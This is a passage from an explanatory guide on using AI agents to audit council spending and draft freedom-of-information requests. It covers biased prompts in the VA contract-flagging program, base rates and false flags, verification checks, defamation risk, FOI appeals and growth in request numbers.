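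Comparisons between places go wrong in a similar way. MuckRock's founders hoped to compare city budgets across the United States, according to MuckRock's *Three predictions about AI's impact on FOIA and how you can help*. They found that some cities include pensions and benefits in each department's budget while others record them separately, and that some combine police, fire and ambulance services. If one town budgets $10 million for its police and records another $4 million of police pensions centrally, while its neighbour reports a single figure of $12 million with pensions included, the neighbour appears to spend 20% more but spends $2 million less. The article warns that AI asked for such a comparison will often give a confident answer that leaves out these differences. A resident should first have the agent list what each town includes in its figure, and drop the comparison if the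 documents don't make that clear.

### Conclusions fixed by the prompt

Lavingia told the model to flag any contract that was not "directly supporting patient care". In an analysis published by ProPublica, outside experts found that the prompt left key terms undefined and included almost nothing about how the VA works. The model flagged contracts for internet service because the internet is several steps removed from a patient. It also flagged audit and compliance work, in one case while describing the work as essential to accurate medical records. Most of what a hospital buys supports patient care only indirectly, so most contracts fit the instruction's criterion for flagging.

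Later changes to the prompt made this worse. ProPublica found that the only clarifications made in response to past errors concerned contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia said a colleague had probably complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough. If a team corrects only the misses, each revision flags more contracts, regardless of how much waste there is. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thought the prompt assumed that contracts are "almost inherently wasteful".

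Campaign groups are more exposed to this than official auditors because they usually, and legitimately, begin with a view. "Find evidence that the council favours this builder" is a poor instruction because an agent can nearly always find something. "List every building contract since 2023 with the number of bidders and the winner" will produce the same answer whether a critic or a supporter of the council uses it. A loaded question also makes invented sources more likely. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni told Tuquero that models often make up references when they find no exact match, "especially if prompted to support a specific point".

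People reason backwards from a conclusion even without AI. After NOTUS exposed the MAHA report's false references, the administration looked for new evidence to fit sentences already in the report. It replaced five of the references with entirely different sources and two with real papers by the researchers it had wrongly named. To support its claim about drug advertising aimed at families, it cited a 2006 study of data from 1994 to 2001. It did, however, soften that claim and drop an unsupported figure on asthma prescriptions.

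An easy safeguard is to test the prompt on cases with known answers. If a resident gives the agent 50 contracts that everyone agrees the council needs and it flags 20 of them, the fault is in the prompt.

### Missing material that nobody mentions

The VA program gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract. The opening pages of a contract contain little beyond summary information, yet the program used them to evaluate the whole contract. In one case the model marked every field "not found". It should have answered "cannot tell", but it assumed the contract covered administrative services and flagged it. The contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients.

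Leaving gaps in the data unmentioned is dangerous in an audit, because a quarter with missing payment records produces no findings, just like a quarter without problems. Human auditors leave gaps unmentioned too. GAO found that 3,751 of the 13,476 contracts on DOGE's list, or 28%, had no contract number or other identifier, which prevented anyone from looking them up. These included every contract from USAID, the foreign aid agency. GAO could trace about half of the USAID contracts only because it had downloaded the page before the identifiers disappeared. DOGE also removed 415 leases from the list without archiving the changes. GAO's recommendation that the site prominently display the limits of its data is still open.

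Before asking for findings, an outsider can have the agent list the files it expected, the files it opened, and the pages it could not read. A simple script should do the counting, because the agent's summary may leave out files or pages the agent missed. The published report should include this list too. "We found no duplicate payments in the 11 of 12 quarters we checked" is a fair claim, but it may be false without the number of quarters.

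### Why most flags can be false

Even an audit with no invented sources and no gaps can produce mostly wrong accusations if real problems are rare. Suppose a council has made 100,000 payments, 1,000 of them irregular, and a test catches 90% of the irregular payments but wrongly flags 5% of the others. The test flags 900 irregular payments and 4,950 proper ones, so about 85% of its flags are wrong.

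The test then finds 900 of the 1,000 irregular payments. It also flags 5% of the 99,000 sound ones, which is 4,950. Only 900 of the 5,850 flags are real problems, so the test's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is about 15%. If a person spends 15 minutes on each flag, checking them all takes about 1,460 hours, or roughly nine months of full-time work. This costs about $44,000 at the $30 an hour assumed earlier for reading a spending bill.

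Catching more of the irregular payments hardly helps. A test that found all 1,000 would still have a precision of only 17%. Cutting the false alarms helps a great deal:

| Sound payments wrongly flagged | Real problems flagged | False alarms | Precision | Hours to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% | 1,460 |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% | 470 |
| 0.1% | 900 | 99 | 90% | 250 |

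The number of flags is also a poor measure of a council's honesty. If only 0.1% of payments were irregular, the original test would still produce 5,085 flags, of which 90 would be real. A headline about "5,000 suspicious payments" could therefore describe a badly run council or a very clean one.

Brazil's Serenata de Amor used a much stricter test. It flagged about one receipt in 375, so even if every flag had been wrong, its false-alarm rate would have been under 0.3%. A stricter test misses more real problems, but this is usually acceptable for volunteers who can investigate only a few hundred cases.

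A second test can remove many false alarms if it uses different evidence. Suppose the agent checks each flagged payment against the supplier's later refunds, and this check keeps 90% of the real problems and 5% of the false ones. That leaves 810 real problems and about 250 false alarms, for a precision of 77%. Running the same model again on the same scan would help much less, because it may misread the same digit twice.

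### Checks that work

If the agent quotes the exact passage behind each finding, a short script can search the saved copy of the source for the quotation and reject any finding where it's missing. That would have stopped the Crawford book, which was cited with a page range but which nobody could have saved a copy of. For academic references, Tuquero describes a quick manual check: search for the title, open the permanent link, and look at the journal issue's table of contents. The MAHA report's anxiety study failed all three steps. A person still has to read the text around the quotation to find out whether it supports the claim, as with the review that had not covered psychotherapy.

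Checking a random sample by hand measures how often the agent is wrong on the auditor's own documents, which no published benchmark can do. Suppose the agent has extracted the prices from 76,000 contracts, the number the VA says it holds. A person picks 300 at random and compares each extracted price with the original contract. If all 300 are correct, the error rate is probably below 1% (three divided by the sample size). At two minutes each, the check takes ten hours, and a sample of 300 would give nearly the same limit for a million contracts.

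The VA program would almost certainly have failed this check. If it had read all 76,000 contracts, the 1,100 entries listed at $34 million each would have been about 1.4% of them. A random sample of 300 would contain about four of these entries on average, with about a 1 in 80 chance of containing none. Lavingia had a tight deadline, but the check would have taken only a day or two.

But a random sample will usually miss a single enormous error, such as DOGE's $8 billion entry. So the person should also check the largest items one by one, even if the small ones turn out to be right. Financial auditors ordinarily do this, and it suits public spending, where a few contracts often make up most of the total.

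GAO's review of DOGE shows that asking officials before publishing can help an auditor disprove a claim or avoid a false accusation. DOGE claimed more than $1.7 billion in savings from a contract for IT support at military hospitals and clinics. Officials told GAO that they had met DOGE to explain the work and that DOGE had agreed to leave the contract alone, and the contract files confirmed this. GAO also found 2,503 listed contracts, 391 of them at USAID, with no record of termination in the federal procurement database. But State Department officials warned that staff cuts had left several thousand USAID contracts without an update in the database. An outsider relying on it would have accused DOGE of inventing some cancellations that were probably real.

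Officials don't always give a useful answer. Air Force contracting staff could not explain why DOGE had claimed $4 billion in savings on a contract whose value they had cut by $3.75 billion, and DOGE never replied to GAO. An auditor should allow a reasonable time, say two weeks, and then publish the question with the reply or a note that none came.

Releasing the data and the code lets others find what the auditor missed. DOGE published its formula for savings, which was the total potential value of a contract minus the amount already committed. GAO applied it and could reproduce the figures for 7,710 contracts, which accounted for only $16.8 billion of the $61 billion claimed. Lavingia posted a version of his code online and invited others to improve it, but the VA had not disclosed the AI's role in choosing contracts, according to GIJN, an international network of investigative journalists.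 The release for an AI audit should also include the prompts and the name of the model, since the VA program's worst fault was in the prompt.

Human review works only if the reviewers have time and information. Lavingia said VA staff corrected the wrong prices and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. VA staff recalled that earlier in the year DOGE had sometimes given them only hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited the defence to 255 characters. ProPublica found at least two dozen contracts on the AI's list that the VA had since cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencer used in cancer research. ProPublica could not establish how much the list influenced those decisions.

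### People wrongly accused

If the resident in the example published all 5,850 flags with suppliers' names, about 85% of the accusations would be false. Even with 90% precision, one in ten would be false. That error rate is fine for a private list of leads but not for published accusations, because a flagged payment may name a sole trader or a junior clerk, whose name will stay in search results long after a correction.

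Deloitte and KPMG were well placed to defend themselves against the Australian professors. Deloitte's general counsel wrote to the committee and rebutted the claims one by one, and Guthrie, one of the professors, apologised "unreservedly". His co-authors attributed the errors to his use of Bard. The firms couldn't have sued for defamation over the submission, because parliamentary privilege protects evidence to an inquiry. A small paving company accused on a website could sue, but it would have no general counsel to rebut the claims.

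In England, someone who sues for defamation must show that the statement caused or is likely to cause serious harm to their reputation, and a company must show serious financial loss. The publisher must then prove that the statement was substantially true, or rely on another defence, such as a reasonable belief that publishing it was in the public interest. Asking the accused person for a reply before publication helps show that the belief was reasonable. A council cannot sue for defamation, but its councillors, staff and suppliers can.

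American law gives critics of officials more protection. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official suing for defamation has had to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Private individuals, including most employees of contractors, usually need to show only negligence. Someone who knew that most of the flags were false and published the names anyway would struggle to defend a suit under either standard.

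These rules still apply to a publisher when a model wrote the sentence. A careful auditor therefore keeps unconfirmed flags private, names people only after checking the documents and asking them for a reply, and describes what the records show. For example, an auditor can prove that "the council paid invoice 1187 twice, and had not explained why by 1 June", but saying that "the council's paving contractor is defrauding taxpayers" requires proof of intent, which a payments file does not contain.

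## Requesting unpublished records with AI help

The payments file shows that the council paid invoice 1187 twice, but not whether the paving firm later returned the money. The invoice and any credit note would settle this, but they are in the council's finance system, so the resident has to request them. An AI agent can draft the request in seconds, but the draft is often too long and too broad, and it may cite law that doesn't exist.

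### Deciding whether to ask, and whom

Some people now make freedom of information (FOI) requests without having planned to. Miller (2026), in *Freedom of Information in the news*, a weekly round-up by a data journalist, describes chatbots that suggest and draft an FOI request when they can't find an answer online. Warren Seddon, who directs FOI at the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), told MPs in May that a new poll suggested around 12% of people had made a request because generative AI prompted them to while they were researching something (House of Commons Procedure Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

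It isn't clear what the 12% is a share of. Seddon gave no sample size and did not quote the question, and the ICO's list of its published surveys, *Views of the public*, did not include the poll in July 2026. If he meant 12% of all adults, the figure is hard to believe, because AI would have had to prompt about as many people in three years as had used FOI since the right began in 2005. *1 in 10 have made an Freedom of Information request* (2022), by the civic charity mySociety, reported that 10% of UK adults had used FOI for themselves or their community, or 14% counting people who had done so for work. mySociety's *How many people use Freedom of Information?* (2022) cites ICO polls with similar results, 12% in 2020 and 10% in 2021.

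More likely, the ICO asked people who had made a request why they did so. Seddon cited the same research as finding that 29% gave another reason, that they were asking about an issue that mattered to them. If the ICO did ask requesters, AI prompted about one in eight of them, which would be less than 2% of adults.

Before drafting a request, the agent should check whether somebody has already released the record. mySociety runs WhatDoTheyKnow, a website that sends people's requests to UK public bodies and publishes both the request and the reply. Alex Parsons of mySociety told the Procedure Committee that the site's big efficiency is that people can find an old answer with a web search instead of asking again. The resident may not need FOI, because anyone with an interest in the council's accounts can ask to see the invoice during the 30 working days when the accounts are open to inspection.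 An agent told to "write an FOI request" may not mention this option.

In future, people could have to request the payments file too. Miller reports that the government is consulting until February 2027 on abolishing the code that makes English councils publish payments above £500, partly on the grounds that people could still use FOI.

Then the agent has to find the right body. Parsons says the UK's law covers more than 48,000. In much of England the county council maintains the roads while a district council runs the car parks, so an agent that knows only the name of the town may write to the wrong one. The resident can avoid this by writing to whichever council's file lists the payment. mySociety's *New ICO guidance* warns people not to assume that AI knows the right authority or the right law. Separate regulations cover environmental information and apply to some utility companies. A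 file about the resident personally falls under data protection law, and in November the ICO published guidance on AI-written requests of that kind, *Subject access requests generated by artificial intelligence* (2026). Scotland has its own FOI law and commissioner.

An agent can also suggest records that a newcomer wouldn't think of, such as officials' AI prompts and the answers they received. These count as recorded information if the tool keeps them, according to the ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*. If a British council used a program like the one that flagged contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, an outsider could request the prompt.

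### Describing the record

Suppose the resident types "write an FOI request about the council's dodgy payments to Brindle & Hay Paving" and sends whatever comes back. The left-hand letter below is an invented example of what such a prompt tends to produce. In the right-hand letter, the resident asks for what they need.

| AI-style draft | Tight rewrite |
| --- | --- |
| Pursuant to the Freedom of Information Act 2000 and the Commissioner's established decisions, I formally request any and all records, contracts, invoices, minutes, risk assessments and internal communications relating to Brindle & Hay Paving Ltd and any associated entities from 2015 to date, including but not limited to evidence of irregular payments. Please also explain why duplicate payments were authorised and what safeguards exist. Failure to comply will result in immediate escalation. | Your payments file lists £4,860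 to Brindle & Hay Paving Ltd on 3 March 2026 and £4,860 to "Brindel Hay Paving Limited" on 17 March 2026, both as invoice 1187. Please email me: (1) a copy of invoice 1187; (2) any credit note or refund from this supplier dated between 3 March and 30 June 2026. |

A finance clerk could answer the rewritten request in a few minutes by searching for the supplier and the invoice number. The original letter would require the council to search eleven years of email. If 30 staff each spent 45 minutes on that search, it would take 22.5 hours. A council may refuse a request that would cost it more than £450, which is 18 hours of work at the fixed rate of £25 an hour.

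The long draft has other faults. FOI gives a right to recorded information, so if nobody wrote down why the second payment went through, the council has no explanation to send. Asking for "evidence of irregular payments" requires officials to decide what is irregular before they can search for it. WhatDoTheyKnow publishes the requests sent through it, so using the site would make the letter's accusation public.

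The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (first published in May 2026; current page dated October) describes complaints from FOI staff about letters like this one. They report that requests made with AI can be very long and repetitive, ask for more information, and make it harder to work out what the person wants. Some requests cite ICO decisions or court cases that do not exist.

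The ICO nevertheless treats such requests as generally valid. It compares AI to other technology that people can use to make valid requests, such as social media. An authority must respond unless the request fails the Act's basic conditions. A false statement about the law does not make a request invalid, though staff may politely correct it.

These reports come from the experience of practitioners, who are more likely to recognise AI when it writes badly, because a short request trimmed by an agent looks like any other short request. Ben Worthy, an academic at Birkbeck who surveys council FOI officers, told the Procedure Committee that AI-written requests tend to be more complicated and need more correspondence, but that some officers found them better because they got to the point. Jenna Corderoy, an investigative reporter who has tried drafting requests with ChatGPT, told the committee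 that its versions were more general and verbose than hers.

The ICO offers authorities text for their websites that advises requesters to ask only for what they are looking for, keep the request short, and check its facts and tone. Miller reports that Cheshire East Council has put some of this advice on its FOI page. mySociety says it would give much the same advice to people writing requests without AI.

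The most useful suggestion, from the Scottish Information Commissioner's *Using AI to make FOI requests*, is to write a draft first and ask the AI to improve it, instead of asking the AI to write the request from scratch. A person who starts with "I want to see invoice 1187" has already fixed the scope and can tell the agent to cut anything beyond it. The Commissioner adds that people can ask AI to simplify its own suggestion, and should number their requests if they send several.

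### Filing, clarifying and counting the days

In the United States, the best-known filing service is MuckRock, which charges $20 for up to four requests. Many agencies still accepted requests only by post in 2024, so MuckRock prints and mails the letters and scans the replies. Paying professionals can send one request to several agencies at once and keep the results private for a time. Newer products promise to handle the whole process. FOIAflow, for example, advertises an autonomous agent that files the request, follows up, appeals and analyses the documents after the user types in a topic. Its sales page includes no evidence of how well this works, and a bare topic is the sort of instruction that produces the left-hand letter.

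If the authority can't tell what a requester wants, it asks for clarification, and the 20 working days start again once it receives a reply. Suppose the council asks on day 15 and the resident takes ten working days to reply. The new deadline is day 45. If an agent monitoring the inbox gets the resident to approve a reply the same day, the deadline is day 35. A clear request would have been due an answer by day 20.

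A fast reply helps only if it is short. The ICO warns that requesters who use AI to read and answer correspondence can end up sending long, complex emails that take staff time to understand. If the council asks whether the resident also wants the supplier's monthly statements, "No, only invoice 1187 and any credit notes" is a complete reply. An unsupervised agent may add new questions, each of which could count as a new request. A person should read every message before it goes out, at least until the agent has shown that it can keep its replies short.

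Agents are good at tracking deadlines, though a calendar would do nearly as well. If the council receives the request on Monday 7 September 2026, the count starts on Tuesday and the reply is due by Monday 5 October. Bank holidays in any part of the UK don't count, so an English council gets an extra day in July for a holiday in Northern Ireland. Language models make mistakes when counting days like this, so the agent should run a short script with the list of holidays. It should then send one polite reminder, not one a day. If the council doesn't reply, the requester has grounds for a complaint. Miller reports that in early December 2026 the ICO was taking enforcement action against a council that had ignored its backlog.

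### Challenging a refusal

The council may refuse to release the invoice because it is commercially sensitive. Many people would give up at this point, because a refusal letter full of section numbers looks final. An agent can explain that the council has to show both that releasing the invoice would harm somebody's commercial interests, or be likely to, and that the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in releasing it. The resident can then ask for an internal review in a few sentences, pointing out that the council has already published the price, has not said what harm releasing the rest would do, and could black out the bank details and send the remainder.

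After the internal review, the resident can complain to the ICO and then appeal to a tribunal, which looks at the whole case afresh. Both are free. Seddon told the Procedure Committee that in central government 20% to 30% of internal reviews change the decision, and that the ICO wholly or partly upholds about 55% of the complaints that reach it. In Scotland, 77% of the Commissioner's decisions in 2025–26 at least partly favoured the requester, according to the Scottish Information Commissioner's *Open Update* (2026). People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so challenges to an average refusal would succeed less often than these rates suggest. The rates may also fall if AI leads people to bring weaker cases.

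AI may matter more after the first request than in writing it. Eirian Walsh Atkins, who runs FOI policy at the Cabinet Office, told the same committee that her department doesn't see much AI in first requests, but does see people use it for complaints and litigation. Seddon thinks it gives people the confidence to continue. mySociety's *Improving FOI and Parliamentary Questions* (2026) argues that these complaints may include valid ones that people would once have dropped because complaining was too hard.

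An invented citation also does the most harm to the sender in an appeal. The Scottish Information Commissioner is unlikely to support unchecked, machine-generated appeals. He can refuse to investigate appeals he finds frivolous or vexatious, and he considers that finding more likely when they contain AI inventions. He asks people to explain why they themselves are unhappy, since an AI tool may supply reasons they don't hold. The resident should look up every decision number on the regulator's website before citing it and leave out any that doesn't appear there, since a letter doesn't need citations.

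AI agents can't shorten the ICO's queue. In May 2026 the ICO needed eight months to assign an ordinary complaint to a case officer, and Seddon expected the wait to reach about 16 months by the end of the financial year. Corderoy put an internal review at 20 to 40 working days. Including that review and the original 20 days, the resident would wait ten or eleven months before anyone at the ICO began work, or about a year and a half if Seddon is right. In August the regulator said it had not received the money to deal with "unprecedented" demand, according to Civil Service World's *ICO warns of growing backlog and insufficient funds* (2026). mySociety points out that slow appeals also help authorities that want to delay, because they know how long it will be before anyone overrules them.

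A narrower request is often more effective. If a council refuses a broad request because it would cost too much to answer, a new request for one invoice could produce an answer in 20 working days, while an appeal against the refusal would still be waiting for a case officer.

### Reading what arrives

The resident may receive a single PDF, but larger requests bring in much messier records. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) describes researchers asking American police forces for reports. Some agencies put many reports in one PDF and others sent separate files. Witness statements, dispatch logs and letters about the request itself were mixed in, so the researchers had to build an inventory by hand before they could begin.

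The California Reporting Project, a group of about 40 newsrooms, collects police records on misconduct and the use of force. By 2023 it had filed more than 2,200 requests through MuckRock and received more than 180,000 files. *RequestAtlas* (2025) describes a tool that researchers spent a year designing with the project's journalists to help them judge whether an agency has sent everything it should have. Reporters used it for more than a year to find missing records and to negotiate with the officials responsible.

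This is good evidence that checking for completeness is worthwhile, though it comes from one group of specialists who knew what a police file ought to contain. The Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *Study* (2025) reports that early attempts to organise the records with AI failed and that human expertise remained essential. Models have improved a lot since then, so the failure may be weak evidence about today's agents. RequestAtlas's designers concluded that even a successful tool exposes the limits of a system in which outsiders request records and agencies respond.

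One resident can do a small version of the same check. The agent marks each numbered item in the request as received, refused or unanswered, and the numbering makes gaps easy to see. If the council sends invoice 1187 but doesn't mention credit notes, it has not answered the second item, because the law requires it to say whether it holds the information.

Current agents read released files fairly reliably. In *FieldGuide*, Hagar (2026) tested one on 38 documents that Chicago police released in response to 18 MuckRock requests. Hagar gave the agent five tasks, from describing the collection to suggesting stories, and compared how it did when opening the files directly, searching an index of passages, or using FieldGuide, a map of the collection by topic.

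| Method | Time | Tokens | Errors found | Quality of story leads (out of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening the files | 10.1 minutes | 2.1 million | 3 | 3.6 |
| Searching an index | 7.6 minutes | 2.5 million | 2 | 2.4 |
| FieldGuide | 6.0 minutes | 1.5 million | 4 | 2.7 |

Hagar found no invented sources and rated none of the errors severe. But one error rated minor was a summary of a use-of-force report that left out the name of the officer involved, which a reporter would not consider minor. The lead scores are based on five leads per method, and the three raters, including Hagar, did not agree closely. Still, the scores are consistent with the idea that an agent directed to the pages most likely to be relevant misses unusual connections. For a release this small, the agent might as well read everything, since all five tasks would cost about $18 at the Fable 5.2 prices used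 for the spending bill.

Newspaper reporters have used agents on far bigger releases. *Epstein Files Engine* (2026) describes a search agent for the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which produced more than 60 profiles of named people in the first weeks. The agent compared each profile with earlier news coverage so that reporters could tell what was new. A resident's agent can likewise compare its findings with the local paper's past coverage.

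### Who gains

People who struggle with formal letters, such as those with dyslexia, limited English or no experience of officials, probably have the most to gain. An agent can tell them that they have a right to request records, turn a spoken complaint into a request and explain a refusal in plain words. This lowers all three costs that Herd and Moynihan describe. Corderoy, who needs no such help, told the Procedure Committee that AI makes the law more accessible and that she was "all for that". The evidence so far is mostly opinion like this, because nobody has published a comparison of how such people fare with and without AI.

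In a survey for the Scottish Information Commissioner, 93% agreed that public bodies should support people who want to access information, but 71% thought there may be a need for limits on using AI to make requests.

The people who most need help with a letter are the least able to notice that the agent has widened their question or made up a decision. The law gives them some protection, since authorities must advise and assist requesters, and a request doesn't have to be a formal letter. "Please send me a copy of invoice 1187", with a name and an email address, is a valid request. Requesters can check anything longer without legal knowledge by using the Scottish Information Commissioner's test, which is that if the person sending the request doesn't fully understand it, the person receiving it probably won't either.

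## How far FOI requests have grown and how much of it is AI

Many FOI offices now receive more requests than ever before, and their staff often blame AI. Official figures only partly support this explanation. Requests were already rising in several countries when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and some of the steepest growth since then has other causes.

### The official counts

US federal agencies received 713,168 requests in fiscal 2015 and 1,707,197 in fiscal 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). In the table of recent years below, "backlog" means requests past their legal deadline.

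| Fiscal year | Requests received | Change | Backlog at year end | Full-time FOIA staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 858,952 | −0.6% | 120,436 | 5,002 |
| 2020 | 790,688 | −7.9% | 141,762 | 5,559 |
| 2021 | 838,164 | +6.0% | 153,227 | 5,363 |
| 2022 | 928,353 | +10.8% | 206,720 | 5,268 |
| 2023 | 1,199,699 | +29.2% | 200,843 | 4,944 |
| 2024 | 1,501,432 | +25.2% | 267,056 | 5,628 |
| 2025 | 1,707,197 | +13.7% | 339,671 | 4,823 |

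Federal FOI requests grew 30% in the seven years to fiscal 2022, despite a dip during the pandemic. That fiscal year ended in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared. Requests then grew 29% in fiscal 2023, 25% in 2024 and 14% in 2025. AI spread and improved throughout this period, so growth should have sped up if AI were the main cause. AI could still be one of several causes if another was fading at the same time.

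The Department of Homeland Security received about a million requests in fiscal 2025, which was 60% of the federal total, and accounted for just over half of that year's increase. Most of its requests come from immigrants, or lawyers acting for them, seeking individual immigration files. That demand depends far more on immigration policy than on software. Only about 56% of federal agencies received more requests than the year before. A tool that anyone can use would probably have increased requests at most of the others too, although numbers at small agencies vary a lot from year to year.

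Lindsay Steel, an official at the Justice Department, which compiles the figures, called the jump in requests in fiscal 2024 "unprecedented" but could not comment on specific causes. The Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *FOIA requests, denials, backlogs, delays, costs surge in FY 2024*, which quotes her, suggests that the causes may include automated requests from partisan groups and the ease of sending requests through FOIA.gov, the government's own website. In a survey in the FOIA Advisory Committee's *2024-2026 Volume and Frequency Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026), one federal FOIA worker gave the example of a request that consisted entirely of the word "hello". Another thought that nonsensical requests had increased "quite a bit" since the website opened.

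Totals can overstate the growth in FOI requests, as British figures show. Central government received 94,526 requests in 2025, 14% more than in 2024 and the most since monitoring began in 2005, according to Markson (2026), in *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests*. The total had also risen by 18% in 2024. But according to the Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2025), almost 90% of that rise was at the National Archives, to which the Ministry of Defence is transferring about 9.7 million files on former service personnel. In the rest of central government, requests rose by 1,357 in 2024, or about 3%. Rosenbaum (2026), in *Asking for more*, explains that the ministry used to treat requests for these files as ordinary business, so they did not count as FOI. A family's request for a grandfather's war record now counts towards the FOI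 total, although families made the same requests before.

The same transfer undermines one argument for blaming AI. A commentary in Local Government Lawyer notes that requests rose from just under 15,000 a quarter in 2022 to over 24,000 in 2025, and suggests a link with ChatGPT because its use spread over the same period. But the Cabinet Office's percentages imply that requests to the National Archives rose from about 2,000 to about 8,400 a quarter over those years, which accounts for about 6,400 of the roughly 9,000 extra requests a quarter.

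Rosenbaum therefore counts only government departments, which received 46,545 requests in 2025, up 21% from 38,536. This rise is better evidence of something new than any of the totals, and Rosenbaum thinks AI is probably one cause. The rise was especially large at the Home Office and the Department for Work and Pensions, which make decisions about individuals' visas and benefits. People with visa or benefit problems often ask a chatbot for advice, and it may suggest an FOI request. But the growth had nearly stopped by early 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026) shows that departments received only 239 (2%) more requests in January to March than a year earlier, while the total for all bodies fell by 10%.

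Most British FOI requests go to local bodies, and nobody collects the numbers for these centrally in England, Wales or Northern Ireland. Before ChatGPT existed, mySociety estimated that councils received about 467,000 requests a year, nearly double the estimates for 2010, according to The MJ, a local government magazine.

Ireland and Washington State have more complete counts. Irish public bodies received 46,277 requests in 2025, 11% more than in 2024 and 65% more than in 2014, according to Irish Legal News' *FOI requests rise to record levels* (2026). Growth has averaged just under 5% a year since 2014, so it has picked up recently. Washington's larger public agencies received 396,442 requests in 2022, according to the Association of Washington Cities' *Check it out! JLARC releases 2022 public records data* (2024). JLARC, the state legislature's audit committee, counted 437,813 for 2023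 in its *2023 Public Records Reporting*. It put the 2024 figure at 483,861. Requests in Washington therefore grew at a steady rate, by 10.4% in 2023 and 10.5% in 2024.

Small offices often report the most dramatic increases but have the least evidence about what caused them. Ann Arbor, Michigan, received 581 requests in 2021 and 937 in 2025, an increase of about 13% a year, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Chautauqua County, New York, had received more than 600 requests in 2026 by 22 June, twice as many as by the same date a year earlier. The county attorney, Emily Woodard, attributed the increase to people using ChatGPT "or something like that". Observer Today's *County says AI creating overload of FOIL requests* (2026) describes this as speculation. Woodard asked for another paralegal, which would cost $105,982, or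 roughly $177 per extra request if the extra requests continue at about 600 a year.

### Families, companies and campaigns

Almost none of these series record why people make requests. But most federal requests clearly have little to do with auditing the government, because most go to Homeland Security and concern a person's own file. The Department of Veterans Affairs received another 7%, many of them also from people who want their own records. The agencies outside the five busiest received 16% of requests, or about 273,000. Requests from citizens checking on an agency's spending are in that group or among the minority at the big departments that aren't for personal records, along with those from journalists, law firms and companies looking for customers.

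Companies' requests are easier to count because some companies advertise their numbers. SmartProcure and Pursuit each send about 180,000 requests a year, according to Newsroom America. Their combined total would equal three quarters of the requests that Washington state's agencies reported in 2024. Both companies collect purchasing records from thousands of public bodies and sell the results to businesses that want government contracts. If a school district's software contract ends in June, for example, a rival supplier would want to know by January. Pursuit has raised $25.5 million from investors, and another startup, Starbridge, has raised $52 million.

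A third firm, NationGraph, claims to send about 10,000 requests a day. Counting only working days, that would be 2.6 million a year, about 1.5 times as many as all federal agencies receive, or about 29 for each of the roughly 90,000 local governments in the United States. Kyle Rowe, the town clerk of Panton, Vermont (population 660), has seen far fewer. SmartProcure's requests to Panton rose from about one a year to one a quarter, and other companies' requests arrive monthly or more often. NationGraph may write mostly to larger places, or its figure may count something other than separate formal requests.

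Companies have made FOI requests for decades, and they could send the same letter to a thousand towns without AI. AI has contributed to the growth in commercial requests mainly by making the replies more useful. A company that receives thousands of contracts as scanned PDFs can now have a model cheaply extract the supplier, price and end date from each, which makes it worth requesting more of them. The public still pays for most of the work of supplying these records. Margaret Kwoka, a law professor at Ohio State University, estimates that agencies recover less than 5% of their costs from commercial requesters.

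Political groups also send requests in bulk. Columbia Journalism Review's *Too Many FOIA Requests, Too Little Transparency* (2026) reports that Metric Media, a right-wing network of more than a thousand websites filled with automatically generated articles, has filed thousands of requests about voter rolls, school curricula and transgender prisoners. Brian Timpone, one of its founders, says the group has sent "far more FOIAs than that" and aims to hold government accountable. New Mexico reprimanded the group in 2023 for selling voter data it had obtained through its requests. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, filed thousands of federal requests in 2024, sometimes several in one minute. A short program can do this, and anyone with some technical skill could have written one twenty years ago.

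An earlier wave of requests, about three months before ChatGPT came out, needed even less technology. Federal law requires American election offices to keep their records for 22 months, so offices could start destroying papers from the November 2020 election in early September 2022. In the weeks before that date, supporters of Donald Trump who believed the election was stolen sent near-identical requests to local offices in many states. Many asked for "cast vote records", which are electronic records of the votes on each ballot. Mike Lindell, a pillow manufacturer who promoted the fraud claims, had urged his followers to request them. Officials had to deal with the letters while preparing for the midterm elections, and some of the senders could not explain what they had asked for because they had copied a template from the internet.

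Metric Media and the election campaigners would both say that they were auditing the government, and legally they were, because the law does not require requesters to have good motives. But a surge organised by a campaign is little evidence of whether ordinary people have gained a new ability. The evidence that they have gained one is Rosenbaum's 21%, the ICO's poll on people whom AI prompted to make a request, and the style of the requests.

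### Signs of AI in the requests

David Cuillier, who directs the Brechner project at the University of Florida, concluded that AI wrote all or part of at least 29% of the requests the US Education Department received in July, up from almost none before 2025. Newsroom America reports this figure but doesn't explain how he identified the AI-written requests. His method matters because detection can miss lightly edited AI text or mistake stiff legal prose for AI.

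The number of requests behind the percentage is also small. beSpacific's *Trump's Education Department Leaves Mountain of Public Records Requests Unaddressed* reports that the department had received just over 4,900 requests since February 2025 when reporters from the news site The 74 reviewed its logs in 2026. That is somewhat under 300 a month, so 29% is about 80 requests a month, and a few prolific users could account for many of them. If other agencies also received almost no AI-written requests before 2025, AI cannot explain why federal requests rose 29% in fiscal 2023 and 25% in fiscal 2024.

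*The impact of AI on UK FOI requests*, a British analysis by foimonkey, covers many more requests, and its method is public. The service manager of WhatDoTheyKnow built a detector by training a small language model on about 38,000 requests from the site's early years and 13,000 that AI models had written for the purpose, then ran it on more than a million real requests. Over 770,000 of these dated from before ChatGPT, so AI could not have written them, and the detector correctly classed 99.9% of them as human. At that error rate, most of the requests it flags should be AI-written once AI writes even a few per cent of all requests.

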